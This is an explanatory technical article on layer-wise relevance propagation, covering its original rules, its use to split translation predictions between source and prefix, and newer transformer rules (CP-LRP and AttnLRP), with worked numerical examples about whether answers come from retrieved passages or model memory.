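# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a way to tell retrieved context from stored memory in language models

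## The question, and relevance propagation as built for image classifiers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) explains a neural network's output by passing one output score backward through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share of it. A group based mainly in Berlin published it in 2015 for image classifiers, to show which pixels a classification depended on. Researchers have since adapted it to language models, where it could help determine whether an answer came from text in the prompt or from knowledge the model acquired in training.

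*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) illustrates that question with Mike Tyson. A model is given a passage in which Tyson was a New York firefighter from 1980 to 1984, and is then asked what he has worked as. It may answer "firefighter", which almost certainly came from the passage, or "boxer", which is not in the passage. The source can be inferred from the answer only because the passage is false. If the passage correctly called Tyson a boxer, the model would answer "boxer" either way, and a reader could not tell from the answer alone whether the passage played any part. This matters to a company that corrects its documents and expects the answers to change with them, because a model that was answering from memory will keep giving the old ones.

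This arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search step finds text related to a question, and the model answers with that text, the retrieved context, added to the prompt. Answering with retrieved context is called open-book, and answering without it is called closed-book. Parametric memory is the knowledge stored in the model's weights after training. To separate the two sources, experimenters often use counterfactual context, a passage edited so that its answer contradicts what the model learned, as in the firefighter case.

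Kahardipraja and colleagues ran these conditions on NQ-Swap, a set of 4,746 questions from real Google searches. They measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's reply. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached 88% with a true passage and 52% with no passage. The model therefore already had the answer to roughly half of the questions, and a correct reply to one of those with a passage present is no evidence of whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. With counterfactual passages, recall of the planted answer was 69%, so the model often followed the text, but not always. Two other open models of similar size had similar results. When Llama was given the single best passage from a search of Wikipedia, its recall was 47%, slightly lower than with no passage.

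### What a transformer adds up

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the model's task as predicting the most likely next token. The model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Explaining why a model answered "boxer" therefore means finding what contributed to the logit of "boxer" at the position where the answer starts.

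Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer computes that number. Each token position has a vector called the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every layer adds to it twice.

The first addition comes from the attention heads. Each head computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of (transformed) vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Only heads move information between positions, so anything the passage contributes to the answer has to pass through them. The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, which processes each position on its own. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear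 function, and multiplies by another matrix. One influential interpretation is that this works as a lookup, in which the first matrix detects patterns and the second supplies a vector to add for each pattern detected. This interpretation is a large part of why researchers look for stored facts in the feed-forward layers.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get the logits. Since every step along the way was an addition, the logit is itself a sum (leaving normalization aside):

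logit = what the heads added + what the feed-forward layers added + what the starting embedding contributes

The terms alone may not show where the answer came from, because each counts only what a component adds directly at the final position. If an early head copies information about "firefighter" to a middle position and a later head carries it to the end, the contribution is counted only under the later head. Tracing the score further back requires a rule for dividing each component's output among its inputs, and LRP is a family of such rules.

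### The backward pass

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) wanted to find how much each pixel of an image x contributes to a classifier's output f(x), a number that is positive if the image contains, say, a cat. In a linear model, as *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* points out, an input contributes its value times its weight. A deep network has many nonlinear steps, so no single product connects a pixel to the output. Bach and colleagues applied the linear calculation one layer at a time, starting from the output.

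The network first runs forward as usual, and the program keeps every neuron's activation. The output neuron then receives a relevance equal to the score f(x). It divides this relevance among the neurons that fed it. Each of those adds up what it has received from above and divides the total among its own inputs, and so on down to the pixels. If every neuron hands on exactly what it received, the total never changes:

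f(x) = … = sum of relevance in layer l+1 = sum of relevance in layer l = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

This property, called conservation, puts relevance in the same units as the score, so a pixel with relevance 0.3 when the score is 3 accounts for a tenth of the score.

Conservation does not determine how to divide the score, however, and some divisions that satisfy it are useless. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, give two examples: assigning every pixel the same share, and assigning the whole score to the first pixel. Bach and colleagues describe a subtler case, a formula that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, so that every input appears to favour whatever the classifier decided.

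The content comes from the rule for dividing. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of input neuron i to neuron j, that is, activation times weight. Neuron j adds up its contributions and a constant, the bias bⱼ, to get zⱼ, and then applies its nonlinear function. The simplest rule of Bach and colleagues gives each input the fraction zᵢⱼ/zⱼ of the relevance Rⱼ. The fraction grows without limit as zⱼ approaches zero, so they added a small positive number ε to keep the denominator away from it:

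Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

In this formula, called the epsilon rule, Rᵢ←ⱼ is the relevance that input i receives from neuron j, and sign(zⱼ) is 1 when zⱼ is zero or more and −1 otherwise. The nonlinear function needs no rule of its own because it has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports that the epsilon rule works well for text, while image models, especially convolutional ones, do better with other rules. Attention and normalization do not have this simple form, and researchers worked out rules for them only later.

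### One neuron in full

Suppose a neuron has inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 1, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of 0.5. The inputs contribute 2, −1 and 1.5, which add up to 3 with the bias. The neuron receives a relevance of 6 from the layers above. This can differ from the neuron's output because it depends on the weights and activations further up. With ε at zero, each unit of contribution receives 6/3 = 2 units of relevance, so the inputs receive 4, −2 and 3, and the bias receives 1. The table adds two variants of the rule.

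| | Value | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, ε = 0 | Relevance, ε = 1 | Relevance, positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Second input | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Third input | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Bias | | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Absorbed by ε | | | | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The second input receives negative relevance because it lowered the activation of a neuron that supported the score. If the neuron's relevance were −6 instead, every sign would flip, and the second input would receive +2 for lowering the activation of a neuron that worked against the score. In the Tyson case, the word "firefighter" in the passage might carry negative relevance for the answer "boxer". Because negative shares offset positive ones, a modest total can hide large opposing parts. Here the three inputs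 total 5 units, with 7 in favour and 2 against. Some researchers, including Kahardipraja and colleagues, discard the negative part before comparing components. They would count 7 here, and the relevance they keep no longer sums to the score.

The 1 unit assigned to the bias reaches no input. According to Bach and colleagues, the inputs together receive Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ/zⱼ), which here is 6 × (1 − 0.5/3) = 5. Whether this breaks conservation depends partly on how the bias is counted. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) treats it as an extra neuron that always outputs one, so no relevance is lost. Another option is to spread the bias's share evenly over the inputs. The problem is smaller in many recent language models, including Llama, because they leave out most biases. Arras and colleagues note that token relevances add up exactly to the logit only when every bias is zero, and they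 suggest setting the biases to zero to check that the code is right.

The stabilizer ε also absorbs relevance, but it limits the extreme values that arise when a neuron's output is close to zero. Changing the example neuron's bias to −2.49 lowers its output to 0.01. With ε at zero, the three inputs then receive 1,200, −600 and 900 units, and the bias receives −1,494. The total is still 6, but the individual values are too large to be usable. Setting ε to 0.1 brings the inputs to about 109, −55 and 82. In the ε = 1 column of the table, the stabilizer absorbs a quarter of the arriving relevance. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used ε = 1 in the classification layers of its networks for tissue images.

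The last column uses another rule from the 2015 work, in a version that ignores negative contributions. The second input's relevance changes from −2 to 0, so a reader would draw a different conclusion about that input, even though the neuron, the arriving relevance and the total of 6 are unchanged.

### Why these rules and not others

Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by judgement. Later the same year, Montavon and colleagues, a group that included several of the same people, used Taylor expansion to justify them. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point with a flat surface. It takes the function's value at that point and adds, for each input, the slope times the distance moved. If the score is zero at the reference point, the slope-times-distance terms, one for each pixel, must add up to the score, apart from an error due to curvature. For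 a classifier that detects buildings, a good reference point would be the same photograph with the building blurred out.

Finding such a point for a whole network is slow and sometimes impossible, and the curvature error can account for much of the score. Montavon and colleagues therefore expand one neuron at a time. A formula gives the reference point for each neuron, and chaining the expansions from output to input gives a backward pass of the kind Bach and colleagues had proposed. The rule for each step depends on what values the inputs can take. If they can't be negative, as after a rectifier (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero), the rule counts only positive contributions. In a test on pairs of handwritten digits, a single expansion of the whole network lost a large fraction of the relevance, while the neuron-by-neuron version kept all of it.

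Their derivation requires every relevance to be zero or positive, which amounts to assuming that no pixel counts as evidence against the object. That may be reasonable for detecting a digit, but it fits badly with a language model whose prompt contains a passage that contradicts its memory, because there one hopes to see evidence against an answer. The epsilon rule keeps negative relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues derive it within the same Taylor framework, as the expansion of a purely linear layer.

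### What a heatmap shows

The result can be read by colouring each pixel according to its relevance, commonly red for pixels that favour the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Bach and colleagues trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and looked at images of a 4. The blank gap at the top of the digit had strong positive relevance for the score "4" and negative relevance for the score "9", since a stroke there would turn the 4 into a 9.

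Each heatmap explains one class score, so the same image has a different heatmap for each class. Relevance can also fall where there is no ink, so Bach and colleagues declined to judge heatmaps by whether relevance fell on the object. They also found that blue sky in photographs seemed to help an aeroplane classifier. Work on language models has been less strict. Achtibat and colleagues check whether the most relevant token falls within the answer in the passage, though they acknowledge that a model may rely on other words.

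Bach and colleagues preferred to test by changing the image. They took 983 fours and 1,011 threes and inverted pixels, starting with the most relevant. The score for the correct digit fell quickly, whereas it fell very slowly when they began with pixels whose relevance was near zero. They also took threes and inverted the pixels that counted against "8", and over part of the range the network classified the result as an 8. This is decent evidence that relevance followed what the network depended on, though they thought the setting somewhat favourable to the method. Digits are simple shapes, and the network classified 99.2% of them correctly. Tests that remove tokens or components from language models descend from this experiment, and their results are less favourable to the method.

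### From pixels to tokens

In 2017, *What is relevant in a text document?* applied the method to text rather than images, marking the words that were evidence for or against a document's topic. In a language model, the backward pass starts from the logit of the chosen token. Each input token is represented by a vector, and the token's relevance is the sum of the relevances of the vector's entries.

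Relevance propagation assigns relevance to inputs and internal components but not to weights, which is a problem for language models because their parametric memory is in the weights. In the worked example, the weight of −1 determines the second input's share but receives none itself. When a model answers "boxer" from memory, the method still divides the logit among the prompt's tokens, so a heatmap over the prompt has no separate entry for memory. A good part of the relevance will presumably go to the name "Mike Tyson", which appears in both the passage and the question. One workaround is to compare the passage's share of relevance with the question's. Another is to stop the backward pass partway and measure how much relevance individual heads and feed-forward layers hold. Researchers have tried both, and both rely on assumptions about how memory use should appear in the relevance scores.

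### The cost of a backward pass

Removal avoids some of these assumptions. It deletes a token, runs the model again and measures how far the logit drops, but scoring every token this way takes one forward pass per token. The question-answering prompts that Achtibat and colleagues used ran from 169 to 4,060 tokens. LRP needs a single backward pass whatever the length of the prompt, plus two forward passes in the memory-saving version they describe. Switching off the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B one by one takes another 1,024 runs for each question, whereas the backward pass that scores the tokens also assigns relevance to every head. Testing combinations of tokens or heads takes even more runs.

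The saving is possible because the forward pass has already computed the activations that the rules need, and each layer's division reuses the one above it. LRP takes more memory than removal, since the program must keep activations or recompute them, while removal needs no more than an ordinary run. Each backward pass also explains only one score. For an answer of several tokens, the pass can start from all of their logits at once, but the result is then a single combined heatmap. LRP also requires access to the weights and activations, so it can't be used on models that their developers offer only as a service. Most of the experiments on retrieved context and memory therefore use open models, typically with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and it is uncertain how far their results carry over to much larger models.

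## First use on two sources of evidence: translation models, 2017 to 2021

Researchers first used relevance propagation to compare two influences on a model's text predictions in machine translation. A translation model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the sentence being translated (the source) and the translation written so far (the prefix). A model that relies too little on the source can produce fluent text unrelated to it, much as a chat model can answer without using a retrieved passage.

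In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network, the type of model that preceded transformers, on 1.25 million pairs of Chinese and English sentences. They traced its internal vectors back to the source words and to the earlier words of the translation, mainly to examine individual errors. In one case the model left out the Chinese negation "bu" and so reversed the meaning of the sentence. The negation correctly had the highest relevance, but the model still wrote "about" instead of a negative word, which shows that high relevance on the right word does not guarantee a correct translation. Ding and colleagues suspected that the preceding words, "will talk", had decided the outcome.

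Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, scored attention heads instead of words. In each layer of their translation models, a few heads had far more relevance than the others, and many of these had a recognizable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its subject. A separate training procedure then removed 38 of the 48 heads in an English–Russian model. This lowered BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, by 0.15 points, and the heads with recognizable functions were removed last. This suggests that relevance had identified heads that mattered, although the relevance scores were not used to choose which heads to remove.

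### Two shares that add up to one

Neither study measured how much of a prediction came from each source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, set out to do that. When the model is about to write token number t, their backward pass starts from the logit of the token that the model ranks highest. Each source token xᵢ receives relevance Rₜ(xᵢ), and each prefix token yⱼ receives Rₜ(yⱼ). The two shares are the sums:

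Rₜ(source) = sum of Rₜ(xᵢ) over all source tokens

Rₜ(prefix) = sum of Rₜ(yⱼ) over tokens 1 to t − 1 of the translation

Because of conservation, the source and prefix sums add up to the logit, so dividing each by the logit gives shares that add up to 1. If the logit is 8 and the source tokens contribute 6, the source share is 0.75 and the prefix share is 0.25. The first token has no prefix, so its source share is 1. Other methods give each token a separate importance score, and those scores need not add up to a fixed total. They can rank the tokens but can't give a proportion, which is why Voita and colleagues chose LRP.

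The translation model was a transformer with an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a set of vectors, and a decoder, which writes the translation. Every decoder layer draws on both the prefix (the part of the translation already written) and the encoder's final vectors, so each one sends some relevance to the encoder during the backward pass. Suppose a decoder has two layers. The upper layer receives 1.00, sends 0.30 to the encoder and passes 0.70 down. The lower layer sends another 0.20 to the encoder and leaves 0.50 for the prefix tokens. The encoder divides its total of 0.50 among the source tokens. The amount inside the decoder shrinks from layer to layer, but the total over all source and prefix tokens is still 1.00.

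The propagation rule treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ · (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻), with α + β = 1

Here zᵢⱼ⁺ is the contribution of input i to neuron j if it is positive, and zero otherwise. The sum of the positive contributions, including the bias if it is positive, is zⱼ⁺. The terms with a minus sign are the same quantities for negative contributions. A positive bias receives some of the relevance, so the token shares sum to 1 only after rescaling. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0, which counts only positive contributions.

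Voita and colleagues also tried α = β = ½. The minus signs cancel in the second fraction, so no token can receive negative relevance with either setting. In the earlier example neuron, α = β = ½ gives the second input +3, the highest relevance of any input, although its contribution was negative and the epsilon rule gave it −2. A share computed with this setting therefore measures how much a token was involved, whether it helped or hindered the prediction. Voita and colleagues reported the same patterns with both settings.

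The softmax inside attention, which turns a head's raw scores into attention weights, does not fit the formula. For this step they used a Taylor expansion around the zero vector and divided the constant term equally among the inputs. Early rules of this kind proved numerically unstable in later work.

### What shifts the balance

Voita and colleagues trained English–French models on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. Each result is an average over 1,000 test pairs that all had the same lengths, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens. They plotted the shares as curves and did not report typical values. Voita explains in a blog post on the work, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions* (2020), that they drew conclusions only from how the patterns changed between conditions.

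Within a sentence, the source share fell as the translation grew longer, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. A prefix that the model had written itself led to a higher source share than one from a human translation, perhaps because machine translations are simpler and leave the model less to work out on the target side.

They also fed the model the beginning of a random sentence in the target language. In the 2020 paper, the model at first relied on the source more than usual, as if recovering from the bad prefix, and the source share fell only as the random prefix grew longer. But Voita, whose post accompanies the version published in 2021, describes a large drop in the source share at every position, even after one random token, with no sign of recovery. The later account presumably supersedes the earlier one. The half-and-half check also comes from the 2020 paper, so it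 deserves somewhat less weight.

Standard training may be partly responsible for the drop. During training, a model predicts each token from a correct prefix, but in use it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by sampling whole translations from the model and scoring them. When given random prefixes, a model trained this way had the highest source share of the models compared. Replacing 10% of the tokens at random during training also raised the source share, but by much less.

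Models trained on more sentence pairs generally had a higher source share, and their relevance was concentrated on fewer tokens. The higher source share lasted for roughly the first 80% of a translation, after which these models relied more on the prefix. A translation model's source share can rise as its stored knowledge grows, because much of what it learns is how to use the source. During training, the source share of the model with 1 million pairs first fell and then rose, and the distribution of relevance was close to its final form after about 12,000 of some 57,000 batches.

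Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, used the same definitions on models trained with few or no human translations. Such models rely on back-translation, in which a model translates ordinary text into the other language to create its own training pairs. Tourni and Wijaya also found distinct stages in training, but the other results were less consistent:

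- For English paired with French or Kazakh, back-translation gave a slightly higher source share than human translations alone. For English paired with Gujarati, it gave a lower one.
- In the French and Kazakh experiments, models trained on less data had a high source share, which is the reverse of the trend that Voita and colleagues found.

The Gujarati models hardly worked. The one trained on back-translation alone scored 0.46 BLEU from Gujarati into English. In both examples that Tourni and Wijaya print, the fully trained model returns Gujarati text close to the source sentence instead of an English translation. Yet back-translation alone produced the lowest source share of the Gujarati experiments. Two examples are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to treat the source share as a measure of how closely the output follows the source, let alone of translation quality.

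### Hallucinated translations

*Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a low source share can identify hallucinations that a model produces itself, as it should if a hallucinating model ignores the source. The random prefixes had supported this idea, but only with irrelevant text that the experimenters supplied. Xu and colleagues misspelled words, changed capital letters or inserted a stray token in English sentences, and collected 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation became unrelated to the original one. The source share in these cases was slightly higher than in the normal translations, by about 0.1.

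In a normal translation, relevance shifts from word to word of the source as the model proceeds, but in the hallucinations it stayed on the same small set of tokens, often near the beginning of the sentence. Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on these patterns and tested it on translations of unaltered text that people had labelled. Given a random hallucination and a random other translation, it ranked the hallucination as more suspect 91.4% of the time for German–English and 96.5% for English–Chinese. The same classifier using attention weights scored 70.1% and 68.6%. Hallucinations made up 45% and 27% of these test sets, far more than in normal use. When the classifier was run on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, nine of the twenty translations it ranked most suspect were hallucinations.

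Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, did find that the source share dropped during hallucinations. They used a different attribution method and induced the hallucinations by adding an unknown-word token to the prefix, whereas Xu and colleagues had damaged the source. In both studies, and in the one with random prefixes, the share rose for whichever part the experimenters had altered. That may explain the disagreement better than any general property of hallucinations. Either way, an answer could still misreport a passage that has a large share of the relevance.

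### From a source sentence to a retrieved passage

Most chat models have no separate encoder. The passage, the question and the answer so far form one sequence, along with template tokens that mark the start and end of each turn. Dividing the relevance among these parts means adding it up over the tokens in each.

In an invented example, the passage correctly calls Mike Tyson a boxer, the question asks what he has worked as, and the model answers "boxer". For the first token of the answer, the passage has a relevance share of 0.55, the question 0.35 and the template 0.10. These shares would not establish that a little over half of the answer came from the passage and about a third from memory.

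In translation models, both sources of evidence were inputs (the source sentence and the translation so far), so all the relevance went to one or the other. In a language model, parametric memory is in the weights, which receive no relevance. The three input shares therefore add up to 1 however much memory contributed, and they don't measure its contribution.

At least two different computations could produce the same shares:

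- The model found "boxer" in the passage, and the question told it what to look for. If the passage had been about a fictional person, of whom the model could have learned nothing in training, the question would still have been needed to select the right detail and would presumably still have received relevance.
- The name in the question triggered a stored fact, and the feed-forward layers supplied "boxer". The passage also contains the name, so it may have helped trigger the same fact and earned much of its 0.55 that way.

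Closed-book answering is the clearest case. With the passage removed, the question and the template receive all of the relevance (1.00), even though the answer had to come from memory. Relevance on the question therefore does not show whether the model used memory heavily or not at all.

The translation shares also left out the contribution of knowledge stored in the weights. When a model writes the first word of a French sentence, the source share is 1 by definition, even though the knowledge that "dog" is "chien" is in the weights. This did little harm because Voita and colleagues were comparing the source with the prefix, and both were in the input. With a retrieved passage, people want to compare the passage's contribution with that of the weights.

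### Shares when relevance can be negative

Unlike the rule Voita and colleagues used, the epsilon rule allows negative relevance, so a "share" depends on how one normalizes. In the Tyson prompt, for example, the word "worked" in the question might favour more ordinary occupations and so count against "boxer". The table splits the same invented shares into supporting and opposing relevance and normalizes them in three ways.

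| | Supporting | Opposing | Net | Share of net total | Share of supporting total | Share of total size, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.55 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 21.7% |
| Question | 1.15 | −0.80 | 0.35 | 35.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| Template | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 13.3% |
| Total | 2.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For the same model, prompt and backward pass, the passage ranks first on net relevance, but the question ranks first on the other two measures. Net relevance lets the question's negative scores cancel some of its positive ones, and counting only support discards the negative scores. Ignoring the sign counts opposition as a form of use, which may suit a test of whether the model took any account of the passage. Some cancellation happens before any of these measures is applied, because a token's relevance is already a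 sum over the entries of its vector.

Net shares can also be negative or greater than 1. If the passage calls Tyson a firefighter and the model still answers "boxer", the passage might receive −0.30, the question 1.20 and the template 0.10. These shares add up to 1, but they are not proportions in the ordinary sense.

The method of Ferrando and colleagues rules this out by construction. In each layer, it measures how close each token's contribution is to the layer's output vector, sets negative scores to zero, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. As a result, a passage opposing the answer can only get a low share, which makes it indistinguishable from a passage with little influence. The method also explains the model's final vector rather than the logit of a particular token, so it can't separate what favoured "boxer" from what favoured "firefighter".

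Two precautions in the translation study are hard to repeat with a chat model. Voita and colleagues compared only sentences of the same length because they did not consider the comparison reliable otherwise. Retrieved passages range from a sentence to several pages, and a longer passage has more tokens that can receive relevance. If the invented passage has 110 tokens and the question has 14, the average relevance is 0.005 per passage token and 0.025 per question token, so the question has five times as much relevance per token but less in total. Voita and colleagues also averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs because, as Voita cautions, relevance for a single prediction can be inaccurate and may understate small contributions. Someone checking whether one particular answer came from a document has no such average to use.

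## Propagation rules for attention and normalization, 2022 to 2025

The LRP rules from 2015 cover only weighted sums and functions with one input and one output, which was enough for most image classifiers of the time. Transformers also use a softmax to turn scores into attention weights, products in which both factors depend on the prompt, and normalization layers. Later work on language models mostly handles these operations with one of two sets of rules, CP-LRP (conservative propagation) from 2022 or AttnLRP from 2024. For the same model and prompt, the two can assign a passage quite different shares of the answer's relevance.

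### Where the older rules fail

An attention head computes a query vector q from the position it writes to. From every position i that it can read, it computes a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. Three steps then lead to its output o:

attention logit: xᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

attention weight: aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / sum of exp(xₖ) over all positions k

output: o = sum of aᵢ · vᵢ over all positions i

Here d is the dimension of the key vectors. Attention logits are internal to the head and differ from the logits that the model assigns to candidate tokens.

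The attention output is a sum of products aᵢ · vᵢ, where aᵢ is an attention weight and vᵢ is a value. The epsilon rule is meant for products in which one factor is a fixed weight, but here both factors change with the prompt. Applying the rule twice, first with the attention weights held fixed and then with the values held fixed, would give each factor the full relevance and double the total. Achtibat and colleagues prove this, and their proof also covers the positive-only rule that Voita and colleagues used on translation models. According to Arras and colleagues, Voita and colleagues restored the total by rescaling the relevances afterwards.

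The softmax poses a different problem because it outputs 1/N for each of N positions even when every attention logit is zero, so part of its output does not come from any logit. A linear approximation puts this part into a constant bias term, together with the approximation error. Voita and colleagues spread the bias term's relevance evenly over the logits, so even a logit of zero can receive some. The next step back divides that relevance by the logit, and the result explodes. When Achtibat and colleagues tested this rule on a LLaMA 2-7B prompt about Mount Everest, the token relevances reached about ±10¹⁵ and the heatmap looked like random noise. With CP-LRP or AttnLRP, the relevances stayed between −4 and 4.

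Normalization layers rescale the vector at each position to a standard size by dividing every entry by a number computed from all the entries, which in Llama models is the root mean square. Doubling the whole vector therefore leaves the output unchanged. A linear approximation that multiplies each input by its slope fails here because the terms sum to zero. That sum measures how the output changes when the whole vector grows in proportion.

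The vector (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so its normalized entries are about 0.85 and 1.13. If the 0.85 carries a relevance of 1 and the 1.13 carries none, a linear approximation of the normalization at the actual input assigns +0.64 to the 3 and −0.64 to the 4, so the total relevance falls from 1 to 0.

Real layers add a small constant ε to the variance (or mean square) before taking the root, so a trace of the relevance survives. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived how much:

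relevance of the inputs = (1 − Var / (Var + ε)) · relevance of the outputs

With typical values (a variance of 1 and an ε of 10⁻⁶), Achtibat and colleagues put the loss of relevance at 99%, but the formula gives 99.9999%. Llama models normalize the final hidden vector before computing the logits, so almost all the relevance would disappear near the start of the backward pass.

### CP-LRP: treating weights and divisors as constants

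Ali and colleagues started from Gradient×Input, which multiplies each input by the slope of the output with respect to it. For a weighted sum, this gives the same result as the epsilon rule with ε at zero, so they could use it to find where a transformer breaks conservation. They found that normalization layers lose relevance and that each attention head breaks conservation by twice the covariance between the attention logits and the vectors it averages, weighted by the slope of the output. This covariance is unlikely to be zero because the logits are computed from those vectors, so an explanation can give some heads too much weight and others too little.

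Their solution is to treat two quantities as constants while computing the explanation. One is the attention weights, which turns the head into an ordinary weighted sum of values. The epsilon rule then applies to each entry of the output vector, with ε at zero:

relevance of vᵢ = (aᵢ · vᵢ / o) · relevance of o

The method treats the attention weights and the divisor in each normalization layer as constants. With the divisor fixed, the layer multiplies each entry by a fixed number, so the entry's relevance passes through unchanged. Some normalization layers also subtract the mean, which is a weighted sum and needs no new rule. The method takes very little code. A programmer marks both as constants, so that no gradient flows through them, and runs Gradient×Input as usual.

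The drawback is that the queries and keys receive no relevance. In the Tyson prompt, the word "worked" in the question may be why a head attends to "firefighter" and not to "York". CP-LRP gives all of that head's relevance to what the head copied, so it misses the part "worked" may have played in directing the head's attention. "Worked" can still receive relevance along other paths.

Ali and colleagues tested the rules on text classifiers built from BERT, an older and much smaller kind of transformer. They replaced every token with a placeholder for unknown words, restored the tokens in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. A good attribution restores the decisive words early and so scores high. On sentences from film reviews, the scores were:

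- 0.664 for a random order
- 0.847 for plain Gradient×Input
- 0.855 with the attention rule alone
- 0.907 with the normalization rule alone
- 0.908 with both

The normalization rule also produced most of the gain on their six other text datasets. On one of these, longer film reviews, the attention rule alone did slightly worse than plain Gradient×Input (0.911 against 0.920). The results therefore supported holding the divisor fixed much more strongly than holding attention weights fixed. Arras and colleagues add that the early code did not yet use LRP's rule for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers, so these results come from a slightly different method than the CP-LRP in later comparisons.

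### AttnLRP: sending relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat and colleagues kept the treatment of normalization and changed the other two rules. For a product such as aᵢ · vᵢ, they give half of the relevance to each factor. One argument for this uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It adds the factors one at a time, starting from zero, and averages each one's contribution over all orders. The product stays at zero until both factors are present, so the factor added last contributes the whole value. Each factor comes last in half of the orders and so receives half.

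A Taylor expansion leads to the same split. Slope times input equals the full product for each factor, which is twice too much in total, and a constant of minus one product corrects it. Dividing this constant equally leaves each factor with half. For a whole head, they first divide the relevance among the products with the epsilon rule and then halve each product's share:

relevance of aᵢ = sum over entries p of aᵢ · vᵢₚ / (2oₚ + ε) · relevance of oₚ

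The values get the other half of the relevance by the same formula, summed over a different index. This equal split keeps the total from doubling. One step further back, each attention logit also passes half of its relevance to the query and half to the key.

Between the weights and the logits is the softmax. Here they use a linear approximation at the actual input and keep the bias term:

relevance of xᵢ = xᵢ · (relevance of aᵢ − aᵢ · total relevance of all the weights)

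The bracket is positive when a position's attention weight carries more than its proportional share of the relevance. Any relevance the logits do not receive goes to the bias term and is not propagated further. The rule keeps this term because a softmax, like a weighted sum with a bias, has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero. Products and normalization layers output zero for zero inputs, so their rules have no bias term. However, zero is a somewhat arbitrary reference point for a softmax, since adding the same number to every attention logit leaves the weights unchanged but changes how the rule divides relevance among the logits.

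Ali and colleagues simply treated the normalization divisor as constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive the same rule from a Taylor expansion around the zero vector, where each output depends only on its own input, so relevance does not have to be split among inputs. The approximation is very poor, though. With an ε of 10⁻⁶, the slope at zero is 1,000, so for a vector with a variance of 1 the linear term is 1,000 times the true output. The derivation still works because it assigns the difference between the two to the same input. The better evidence for the rule is probably that it improves attributions.

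### One head under both methods

Suppose that a head reads two tokens of the Tyson passage, "firefighter" and "York", with these numbers:

| | Attention logit | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "firefighter" | 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| "York" | 0 | 0.119 | 0 |

The output is 0.881 · 1 + 0.119 · 0 = 0.881. Assume that the relevance arriving from above is also 0.881.

With CP-LRP, the calculation is already finished. "Firefighter" supplied the whole weighted sum, so it receives all 0.881.

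AttnLRP first splits the 0.881 equally between the value of "firefighter" and its attention weight, so each receives 0.440. The softmax rule then gives the attention logit of "firefighter" 2 · (0.440 − 0.881 · 0.440), which is 0.105. The attention logit of "York" is zero, so it receives nothing. The bias term absorbs the remaining 0.335. Finally, AttnLRP divides the 0.105 equally between the key of "firefighter" and the query. The table compares the results and includes plain Gradient×Input. The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

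| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| "firefighter", through its value | 0.881 | 0.440 | 0.881 |
| "firefighter", through its key | 0 | 0.052 | 0.210 |
| "York" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Query position | 0 | 0.052 | 0.210 |
| Bias term of the softmax | none | 0.335 | none |
| Total | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.301 |

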